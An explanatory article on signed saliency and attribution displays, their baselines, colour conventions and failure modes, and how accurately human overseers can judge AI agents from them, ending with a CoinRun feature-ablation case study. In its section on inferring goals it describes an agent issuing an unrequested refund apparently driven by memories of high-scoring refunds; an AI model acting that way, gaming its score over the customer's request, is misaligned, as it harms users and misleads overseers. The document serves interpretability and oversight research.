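# Signed saliency displays and the accuracy of human judgments about AI agents

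## What a signed saliency display shows and what the overseer must judge

A saliency map is a picture, laid over the input of a machine-learning model, that marks which parts of the input contributed to one of the model's outputs. A signed saliency display also shows whether each part pushed the output up or down. Researchers make these pictures for image classifiers, language models and agents, which are systems that choose one action after another to earn a reward or complete a task. An overseer is a person who must judge what an agent is doing and why, and whether to accept, correct or stop it. Whether signed displays lead overseers to true conclusions has to be tested. The answer depends partly on choices made before the overseer sees the display: which output to explain, what to compare it with, and how to colour the result.

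### An agent and its outputs

Take an agent that plays a platform game. Each level ends with a coin, and the coin is the only reward. At every moment the agent receives one frame of the game, and a neural network turns that frame into outputs of two kinds. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions: here a probability for each available move, from which the program draws the next one. The value function is the network's estimate of the reward the agent will collect from the present situation onward. With a single coin as the only reward, a value of 0.90 means roughly that the network gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of reaching it. (Roughly, because such estimates usually discount rewards that lie further off.)

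An attribution gives each part of the input a number that measures how much that part contributed to one chosen output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the possible cause. The baseline is often a black image for pictures, and for text it can be a string of zeros in place of the words. They justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The same calculation works on a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the network whose units may respond to whole objects. The usual baseline there is zero activation.

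A signed saliency display shows attributions for one chosen output, so an agent with nine moves and one value estimate has ten different sets of attributions for the same frame.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. An obvious attribution method multiplies each feature by its gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this method fails, using a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output rises by 1, and only x can have caused the rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the method attributes nothing to x.

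Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the change in the feature from baseline to input. In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so x receives its full credit of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

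The attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To see why, write g(α) for the model's output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g at any point is the sum, over all features, of the distance each feature travels times its gradient there. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it also gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over sample points, which they say takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. Comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) is then an easy check on the numerical error.

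Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. Another method, from the economics of cost-sharing, averages over every order in which the features could change and gives each number one half. Both answers add up correctly, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them is "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because no other single path always treats interchangeable features alike.

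Integrated gradients is still widely used. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* as the standard choice for tracing which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour, though noisy and computationally demanding on deep networks. They got better results from RelP, a substitute that needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

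### One frame, drawn four ways

Suppose the value is 0.90 for one frame and 0.80 at the baseline. The attributions must then sum to the difference, 0.10. Added up within each object, they might be +0.15 for the coin, −0.08 for an enemy and +0.03 for a wall.

The other 0.80 is the baseline value, which is not attributed to any object and does not appear in the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes a near-zero score in its definition of a baseline. Such a baseline is usually available for an image classifier but may not be for a value function, since an agent that finishes most levels may have a high estimate before anything in particular comes into view. An overseer who thinks the picture explains the whole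 0.90 is therefore mistaken, because it explains only one ninth of it. The choice of baseline also affects the balance of positive and negative attributions. If the baseline value had been 0.95, the attributions for the same frame would have to sum to −0.05.

Captum, a common open-source attribution library from Meta, can draw these numbers in four ways: positive values only, negative values only, absolute values, or all values with their signs. The default is absolute values, so a user who doesn't change the setting gets a map without signs. Another function shows several maps side by side. The table applies Captum's scaling rule to the example, treating each object as one cell of the map, with 1.00 as the strongest colour.

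| Display | Coin (+0.15) | Enemy (−0.08) | Wall (+0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned map | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Positive-only map | 1.00 | blank | 0.20 |
| Single signed map | 1.00, positive hue | 0.53, negative hue | 0.20, positive hue |
| Split display, positive panel | 1.00 | blank | 0.20 |
| Split display, negative panel | blank | 1.00 | blank |

An unsigned map shows only the size of each contribution. The overseer can see that the enemy matters about half as much as the coin, but not whether the enemy raised or lowered the estimate. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) excludes the classic saliency method from its comparison because that method takes the absolute value of the gradient, which removes the difference between evidence for and evidence against.

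A positive-only map does not show the enemy, so the overseer cannot tell whether it lowered the network's value estimate or had no effect. The contributions of the two visible objects add up to 0.18, more than the 0.10 to be explained, so the frame looks safer than the network's estimate implies.

A single signed map normally uses a diverging colour map, which has a neutral colour for zero and a different hue on either side. It preserves the sign and relative size of all three objects' values. The losses are smaller here and harder to notice. The wall, at a fifth of full strength, is close to the neutral colour and may look blank. The map also hides opposing contributions at the same spot, because each spot can have only one colour. If the coin's +0.15 were the sum of +0.20 from one set of hidden units and −0.05 from another, the map would show only the +0.15. For colour images, Captum also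 sums the colour channels before any other step.

Signed saliency displays have no common colour convention. Ancona and colleagues describe red as marking features that raise the output and blue as marking those that suppress it. Captum uses green for positive and red for negative, and keeps blue for its unsigned map. In *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a library for language models, the colours in the classification view stand for the different classes. Someone who moves between these displays without reading the legend could misread a feature that supports an output as one that counts against it.

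A split display puts positive and negative attributions in two separate panels. Researchers who studied an agent for the video game CoinRun used this layout and described the panels as good news and bad news. It can preserve opposite contributions at the same spot if the software separates them before adding anything up. The drawback is that strengths may not be comparable between panels. Captum filters by sign first and then scales each panel to its own largest values, so the enemy at −0.08 looks exactly as strong as the coin at +0.15. An enemy at −0.001 would look just as strong if it were the only negative item. Captum prints a warning about stretching very small values only when they are below 0.00001. With one scale for both panels, the enemy at −0.08 would appear at 0.53, as it does on the single map.

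### Signed attributions for language-model agents

For a language model the input is text, and attributions go to tokens, the words or word fragments the model reads. The simplest signed display is highlighted text. Captum colours each token green or red, and *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) used signed token scores to compare how far a user's question and its background wording drove the safety decisions of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An agent adds a long history of messages, tool results and stored memories, and the newest methods for agents often lose the sign. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one step at a time and record how much each step changes the log-probability of the action the agent took. A step can score below zero, and the scores sum to a difference between two outputs, much as with integrated gradients.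 But the display marks only the top-scoring steps and sentences, so it is a positive-only map. The gradient score in Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, adds up absolute values, so it has no sign. Attribution graphs keep the sign. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw them between features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can often label. Each link carries a positive or negative number, and the links into a feature add up to its input. When the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport, features related to basketball had positive links to the answer "basketball" and negative links to "football". Ameisen and colleagues note, however, that attribution in general does not handle inhibition well. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made such graphs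 available for popular open models, with an interactive viewer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read what each single neuron adds to the output, but they report that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features or on directions in the model's internal activity.

### Four judgments

An overseer looking at the coin, enemy and wall on the screen may want to know what the agent reacts to, what it will do next, what goal it pursues, or whether its output is correct. A single picture provides much more evidence about some of these than others.

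A signed saliency display comes closest to showing what the agent reacts to. The +0.15 on the coin means that the value estimate drew on that patch of the frame, given the baseline. But that number is the coin's share in an explanation of the estimate, and it can be a poor prediction of what would happen if the coin were gone. In the example where the output is the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients gave the second number, 3, no credit, yet setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 0. An intervention test is therefore needed, which changes the input or the model and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. For example, one could paint out the enemy and check whether the value estimate rises. Such tests measure faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes. Ameisen and colleagues ran a version on their graphs. They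 switched features off, compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. That is good evidence for the graphs in general, but any one of them could easily still contain a wrong link.

Predicting the agent's next move takes a further judgment, because the map explains the value function and the move comes from the policy. An enemy with an attribution of −0.08 is compatible with the agent jumping over it, waiting for it to pass or running on. An overseer who expects a retreat because the enemy appears in the negative colour is relying on their own idea of how to play. Attributions for the policy would be more relevant, and they could have the opposite sign. If seeing an enemy makes a jump more likely, the enemy has a positive attribution on the map for "jump" and a negative one on the map for value, and both maps are correct.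 Language-model agents raise the same difficulty within a single action. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. A single ranking of what mattered would mix the influences on the decision with the source of the number, so their method also takes the auditor's question as input.

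An agent's goals are even harder to infer from a saliency map. If every training level had its coin beside a wall at the far end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level could produce much the same map. The coin's larger share of the saliency is weak evidence that the coin is the goal. Testing the agent on a level with the coin somewhere else would give far better evidence than another hundred maps of ordinary levels. The main example in Qian and colleagues has a similar gap. A customer asks for news of a delayed parcel, the agent immediately issues a refund, and the attribution points to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. This shows what the agent reacted to, but concluding that it seeks high scores, and would bend other rules to get them, is a further inference that needs testing in other situations.

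A signed saliency display can help an overseer see what an agent reacted to and still mislead them about whether the output is correct. The sum property holds for wrong outputs as well as right ones. If the network mistakes a yellowish patch of background for a coin, the value rises, the patch receives a positive attribution, and the attributions still add up. An overseer can catch this error by comparing the map with the frame, since there is no coin where the colour is. But if the coin is real and the estimate is too high because of a pit just beyond the edge of the screen, the map does not reveal the error. Strong colour on the coin and the enemy, each with the sign a human player would expect, can make the agent seem to understand the scene, and an overseer may then trust the 0.90 as well. An acceptable output can also have a poor basis. Liu and colleagues point out that an action may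 look correct and compliant while its history reveals unnecessary use of tools.

### Accuracy and calibration

To measure how accurately overseers judge an agent, an experimenter needs known answers to compare their judgments with. The source of the answer depends on the judgment. If overseers judge what the agent reacts to, the answer can come from an intervention test or from using an agent built to depend on only one thing. If they predict its next move, the answer is the recording of what it did. The agent's goal is harder to establish, because the experimenter knows which reward it was trained on, but it may have learned to pursue something else that worked equally well in training. To check correctness, the experimenter can let the agent play on many times from the same frame. If it reaches the coin in 60 of 100 runs, a value of 0.90 was too high, however sensible its attributions looked.

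Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the correct answer, and it means little without a comparison. With nine possible moves, random guessing is correct about 11 per cent of the time. But if the agent moves right in 70 per cent of frames, an overseer who always answers "right" scores 70 per cent without looking at any display. The useful comparison is with people who watch the same agent with no saliency map or a different one.

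Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose an overseer judges 20 clips, says "90 per cent sure" each time and is right on 12. Their accuracy is 60 per cent, so they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. A colleague who is right on the same 12 clips but says "60 per cent sure" each time has the same accuracy and perfect calibration. A display could raise confidence without changing accuracy, so an experiment has to measure both. Asking people whether they found the display helpful measures neither. Overseers use their confidence to decide when to let the agent carry on and when to stop it or ask for a second opinion. The overseer who is 90 per cent sure will probably let the action proceed, while the colleague, who is wrong just as often, has a reason to check.

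## Whether the plus and minus signs are right: evidence from theory and synthetic tests

Even a careful overseer will misjudge an agent if the display puts an object in the wrong panel. This can happen because the method computes the attribution incorrectly or, perhaps more often, because it correctly computes something other than what the overseer wants to know.

### The baseline

Suppose a model has one input, f(x) = 2x, and x is 0.3. Integrated gradients gives the input an attribution of 2 × (0.3 − 0) = +0.6 from a baseline of 0, and 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4 from a baseline of 0.5. Both numbers are correct, because the output at 0.3 is 0.6 above the output at 0 and 0.4 below the output at 0.5. The minus sign means only that x is lower than the baseline, since raising x would raise the output in both cases. If x is the activity of a hidden unit that responds to coins, a faint coin counts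 in favour of a high value when the baseline is zero activation, and against it when the baseline is the unit's average activity.

A baseline can also change unintentionally. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then adjusted a copy to give identical outputs for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. In the small example, the copy computes 2(x + 1) and receives −0.7 instead of 0.3. With a baseline of zero for both networks, the attribution changes from +0.6 to −1.4, because zero represents black in the first network's images and white in the second's. Using a black image as the baseline gives both networks the same map, but this works only for uniform shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network to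 cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients maps from both baselines.

Positive signs have the same weakness. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. At x = 1.5 the output is 0.5, so the attribution from a baseline of 0 is +0.5, yet raising x further lowers the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods built on the averaging rule from cost-sharing. A user who has only such an attribution is not guaranteed to do better than a random guess about whether the output rises or falls with the feature near the given input. The proof assumes a class of models, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input. The result is worst-case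 because it requires the user to be right about every model in the class, and a particular trained network may behave much better. But the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and it recommends querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs instead of relying on the attribution.

The misreading is common in print. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites examples from published applied work, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution, and calls such claims unsupported without strong extra assumptions. Under that reading, raising x by one unit in f(x) = 2x would change the prediction by +0.6 or −0.4, depending on the baseline, but the true change is +2.

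Attributions do better when the baseline matches the overseer's question. *FlyHack* (2026) describes a test that replaced connections one at a time in a computer model of the fly's visual system and compared the measured effects with attributions. The most important connections ranked highly under every baseline, but the effect sizes were meaningful only for the intervention that the attribution was built to describe.

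### Correlated inputs

When two objects always appear together, training does not determine how a network divides the credit between them. Suppose every level ends with a coin beside a wall, and the value estimate should rise by 2 points when they come into view. One network could learn to add 1 for each object, while another could learn to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

| In view | Network A | Network B |
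|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

The two agents behave identically on every training level. Measured from a frame with neither object, the wall gets +1 in A and −1 in B, and both attributions are exactly right. B's estimate would fall at a wall without a coin, but no such wall occurred in training, so the reward never favoured that reaction, and another training run could easily produce A. An overseer who sees the wall in B's negative panel might miss this and conclude that the agent has learned that walls are bad. The overseer can tell which network is on the screen by painting out the coin and checking whether the estimate rises or falls relative to the empty frame.

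Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about rankings. If two inputs are strongly correlated, no method can rank every pair of inputs, match each trained model and still give the same ranking after retraining. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. Their theory uses attributions without signs, so it does not show how often a retrained network would move an object from one panel to the other. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models. This makes more sense for someone studying the data than for someone overseeing one agent, because averaging A and B gives +2 for the coin and 0 for the wall, which describes neither A nor B.

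A network can classify pictures correctly without using all the features its designers expect. In a small experiment in *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. It was also right every time when shown only the edge objects, but was no better than chance, at 50%, when shown only the central ones. Someone who assumed that it used both objects would have marked a correct saliency map as wrong.

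### Cancellation

If a coin has an attribution of +5.0 and an enemy has −4.9, the two together move the value estimate only 0.1 above the baseline. A split display that scales each panel to its own maximum still draws both objects at full strength, so the overseer sees strong evidence for and against. The large attributions may reflect real effects, in which case removing the enemy could raise the estimate sharply. They may also come from correlated inputs, since +50 for a coin and −48 for a wall would produce the same 2-point rise as +1 for each.

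Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, reported a related effect in a short paper on handwritten digits (*A Note about* (2018)). As they replaced more of a network's weights with random numbers, the sum of the attributions approached zero. The maps still showed a lot of structure because the software rescaled each one to fill the colour range. They printed the sum under every picture, which at least lets viewers notice when it is close to zero.

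Cancellation before the map is drawn has the opposite effect and makes a busy region look empty. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) examines maps for a drawn cell with a red border. One method, Guided GradCAM, gave negative values to the green and blue channels, which is reasonable if those colours would suggest a different class. But if the software adds up the channels, +0.30 for red and −0.15 each for green and blue sum to zero, and the border looks blank. Adding the channels can therefore easily hide mixed signs on one object, a pattern researchers also saw on the buzzsaws in CoinRun.

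### Value and action

An agent does not necessarily avoid an object that lowers its value estimate, because it chooses by comparing moves, and a hazard can make all of them worse. Suppose that, with no enemy in view, an agent can expect 0.90 from running on and 0.85 from waiting. If an enemy lowers both values by 0.08, running is still better, at 0.82 against 0.77, and the agent runs on. If the enemy instead lowers running by 0.20 and waiting by 0.05, waiting becomes better, at 0.80 against 0.70, and the agent waits. The two value maps would look almost the same despite the different actions, because the best available value falls by 0.08 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

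In many agents the connection is even weaker, because the value output is used only during training and not to choose moves afterwards. The two outputs often share most of the network, so an object that affects one often affects the other, though not always with the same sign.

Explaining the policy instead creates a different problem, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. Networks usually compute a score for each move and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. With a score of 2 for jumping and 0 for running, the probability of a jump is 0.88. If a wall adds 1 to the score for running, the probability of a jump drops to 0.73. The wall is then negative on a map of the jump probability but blank on a map of the jump score, which is still 2. An overseer who sees the wall in the negative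 panel cannot tell whether it lowers the score for jumping or raises the score for running.

### Networks with known answers

To test signs directly, Zhang and colleagues built a network by setting every weight by hand. In their main test, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour and picks the most common. This construction determines the correct map, which gives +1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. The other three colours get −1 because the map explains the probability of the winning colour, which falls when one of the others gains pixels.

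Zhang and colleagues gave each method an F1 score, which combines how much of the attribution falls on the right pixels with how many of the right pixels it covers. The pass mark was 0.5. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs but failed when they scored positive or negative attributions separately. It also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In another test, they blacked out random sets of pixels and compared the network's output with the attributions of those pixels. The correlation for DeepSHAP was negative.

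DeepSHAP's wrong signs may be partly due to its baseline, though. The baseline was black (0, 0, 0), while the background that the network ignores is (20, 20, 20), a grey that looks almost the same. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, and black is one of them. Integrated gradients also failed with the black baseline, and passed when the baseline was the true background. This test has no such result for DeepSHAP. But in a version of the network without the unpredictable responses, DeepSHAP rose from sixth to second of eight methods on the blacking-out test, which suggests that the baseline caused many of the wrong signs. An overseer who accepts a library's default baseline of zero could get wrong signs for the same reason.

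Intervention tests can go wrong for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues ranked the eight methods with three standard tests that insert, delete or replace pixels, then compared each ranking with the one based on the known answers. The rank correlations were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 in the network with unpredictable responses, and 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 in the network without them. Someone who paints out an enemy in solid black may therefore measure the agent's reaction to a black rectangle. Ordinary background from the game is a safer replacement.

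Tjoa and Guan had earlier tested eight attribution methods on trained networks, using generated images of cells in ten classes that differ in shape, border colour and number of tails. The correct map for each image had high values on the features that distinguish the class, lower values on the rest of the cell, zero on the background and no negative values. The networks were three standard image classifiers that reached 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, and the methods were compared on 1,600 images. DeepLift, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, and DeepLiftShap, which combines DeepLift with SHAP, put negative values on some of the distinguishing features. Both methods would have recovered much more of the correct region if the signs had been ignored, and Tjoa and Guan doubt that the negative values mean evidence against the class.

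This is weaker evidence than the hand-built network provides, because the designers chose the correct maps rather than deriving them from the networks. Three of the classes are rectangles that differ only in border colour. A network could use part of a border as evidence for a rival class, in which case a negative value there would be correct. Still, in two quite different tests, methods related to DeepLift highlighted the right place but gave it a doubtful sign.

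### Tests on language models

Intervention tests of the sign in language models gave mixed results in 2026. The best of them is in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), which compares signed attributions with the effects of patching (replacing part of the model's internal activity). The signs agreed in 89 per cent of 82 cases, but 55 of the 82 effects were negative, so always answering "negative" would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The comparison was added only after a prediction about average effects had failed. The attributions are also gradients that describe the same change as the patch, so the signs may agree partly because the model responds smoothly to small changes.

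Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much worse results from GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the sentiment of film reviews from features inside the model, and computed each feature's attribution to the probe's output. Then they changed 116 features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Averaged over many sentences, SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was between −0.05 and −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The attribution methods agreed with one another far better, at 0.42 to 0.80 for size, so agreement between two maps is poor evidence that either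 is right.

Subtracting a baseline probably caused some of this failure. With a linear probe, a feature's attribution is its weight times its difference from its average in a background sample. Over many sentences from the same dataset, those differences nearly cancel, so the sign of what remains is close to random. The probe's weights, which need no baseline, did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Attributions for single sentences, which are closer to what an overseer would see, had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14. Another limitation is that the attributions explain the probe, but the effects occur in the language model, which may not use the same features to choose a word. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reading signs from a probe than against signed attribution for the model's own output.

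*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also compares probes with interventions, and their signs disagree for 22 to 36 per cent of feature-task pairs. But sampling noise alone would produce even more disagreement, so the figure is little evidence of how often the probes are truly wrong.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions picked out the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word, the score was 0.52. If the same holds for agents, a map will help little when an estimate is low because something is missing from the frame.

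Removing features with strong positive attributions can also have no measurable effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether a language model can detect that researchers have altered its internal activity. Removing the contributions of the 200 features with the strongest positive attributions for the answer "Yes" did not measurably change the detection rate, while removing those of fewer than 200 features with negative attributions cut it from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. These attributions count only a feature's direct effect on the answer, not its effects through later layers.

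The sign can mislead about the correct answer as well. In *TRACE* (2026), five audio models answered yes-or-no questions about recordings, and each stretch of sound received a positive attribution if it pushed the model towards "yes". Positive attributions dominated the relevant stretch whatever the correct answer was. When the correct answer was "no", the net attribution was still slightly positive (+0.019), and only two of the five models had the expected negative sign. These signs may still accurately reflect what the models computed.

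### The dispute over sanity checks

Researchers can test a saliency method without knowing what the correct map is. If the map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output end, and found that the maps stayed similar visually and by rank correlation. They took the maps' absolute values, which removes the signs, before comparing them.

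Sundararajan and Taly replied that dropping the signs produced much of the result. They repeated the test for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. With the signs kept, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network fell to 0. Without them it stayed close to 1, mostly because nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in these images are black, and a black pixel has zero attribution in every network when the baseline is black. If two lists of random positive numbers have half their entries set to zero in the same positions, their rank correlation is already above 0.8. Leaving out the black pixels reduced the unsigned correlation to about 0.4. The rest comes from the integrated gradients formula, which multiplies a gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large attributions whatever the network has learned. Multiplying real images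 by random numbers gave a similar correlation of 0.42.

Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative attributions in separate channels, an early argument for something like the split display. In their signed pictures, parts of a digit 8 changed from positive to negative as they randomised the network.

Later that year, a second paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), tested maps with and without signs, including on larger networks. For integrated gradients on the image classifier Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which agrees with the reply. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop after randomising only the last layer. But the unsigned correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained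 visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomised. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed. For a network trained on random labels, Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit as positive.

The two sides therefore agree on the narrow point that much of what training contributes to an integrated-gradients map is in its signs, and that a map without them shows mostly the input picture. This is a good reason to keep the signs, but it does not show that they are correct. If we replace the sign of each pixel in any map with a random one, the new map's signed correlation with the original will be about 0 and its unsigned correlation exactly 1. This is an extreme version of the pattern in the dispute, even though the new signs are meaningless.

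*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that maps of pure noise score extremely well on randomisation tests. It also shows that a network with random top layers can keep much of its original behaviour, so an accurate map should change only partly. Test results also depend on the images. Guided Backprop and the ordinary gradient both passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used tasks designed so that different objects determine the label.

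Neither side measured what people see in these maps. Sundararajan and Taly called for research on how viewers interpret the difference between a trained and a random network. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst judging by eye alone could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

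## What experts concluded from saliency maps of agents, and what interventions showed

Experts who study an agent's saliency maps usually conclude something about its behaviour, for instance that it avoids buzzsaws or aims for gaps in a wall. Interventions can test such claims. The most detailed case concerns CoinRun, a platform game like the one in the earlier examples. In 2020, researchers examined a CoinRun agent with a split display and tested part of their interpretation. A year later, other researchers moved the coin, and their own agents ran past it.

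### The good-news and bad-news panels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must dodge obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates every level from scratch, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised route. The 2020 team trained a network on the game for about 2 billion time steps. The network had no memory, and three of its nine moves did nothing. Two small squares in the corner of the frame showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, because the network could not otherwise tell speed from a single frame. The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200.

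To build the display, the team computed integrated gradients for the value function from the third of five convolutional layers, with zero activation as the baseline. They chose that layer because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others. The value at this baseline was the same order of magnitude as the agent's average value, so the attributions show roughly how a frame differs from an ordinary one.

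The layer has 32 channels, each with its own grid of attributions. That was too many to look at, so the team grouped them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers with a few recurring patterns. Because attributions can be negative, the team first separated the positive and negative parts and entered both as positive numbers. Each resulting pattern, or feature, got its own colour. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the pieces of game frames that activated it most strongly and named what they saw. Their main example has four features: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixed one for the agent or an enemy moving right.

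The finished display has the frame on the left, the good-news panel in the middle and the bad-news panel on the right. Colour shows the kind of object, and only the panel shows whether the attribution is positive or negative. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80 per cent of the attribution, so the team blurred points like these into circles whose area shows their strength. This makes strength easier to judge and location slightly harder. The full interface plays back an entire episode in this form, along with the network's outputs and the agent's moves.

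### Explained failures and imagined objects

The team went through a few of the agent's rare failures step by step. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent, which had no memory of the saw, drifted too far right in mid-air and hit it. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, stepped off a box by accident and landed on an enemy. In the third, the platform it was heading for moved below the edge of the screen, and the agent fell short. Unlucky random draws of the agent's moves often contributed to these failures.

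These accounts are plausible, and the frames alone support much of them, since they show the enemy covering the saw. But the team chose the examples by hand and reported no test of the accounts. An easy test would have been to draw the hidden buzzsaw back into the frame and check whether the agent steered away.

To find errors in the value function, the team searched for moments when a move turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. In one, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step. The team traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network had apparently mistaken for a coin. In another, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent for one step, apparently because the network mistook the agent's own character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the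 screen, but the circle around the character was larger. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

In both cases, comparing the display with the frame exposes the mistake. The false coin is the more convincing of the two. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had substantial positive and negative attributions, and the team had no good explanation for this. They warned that attributions can behave strangely when an unusual event drives the network's outputs to extreme values. An overseer would most want an explanation of frames like these. Part of the attribution may also fall outside the coloured features, and the interface shows it as a separate remainder.

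### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The team's strongest evidence came from editing the network. If a feature really detects buzzsaws, deleting it should make the agent run into them. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of the layer's channels, and the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

removes whatever part of the activity lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The team built this matrix into the weights of the next layer. In practice the edit came close to switching off one channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the levels it failed, by the object that caused the failure.

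| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

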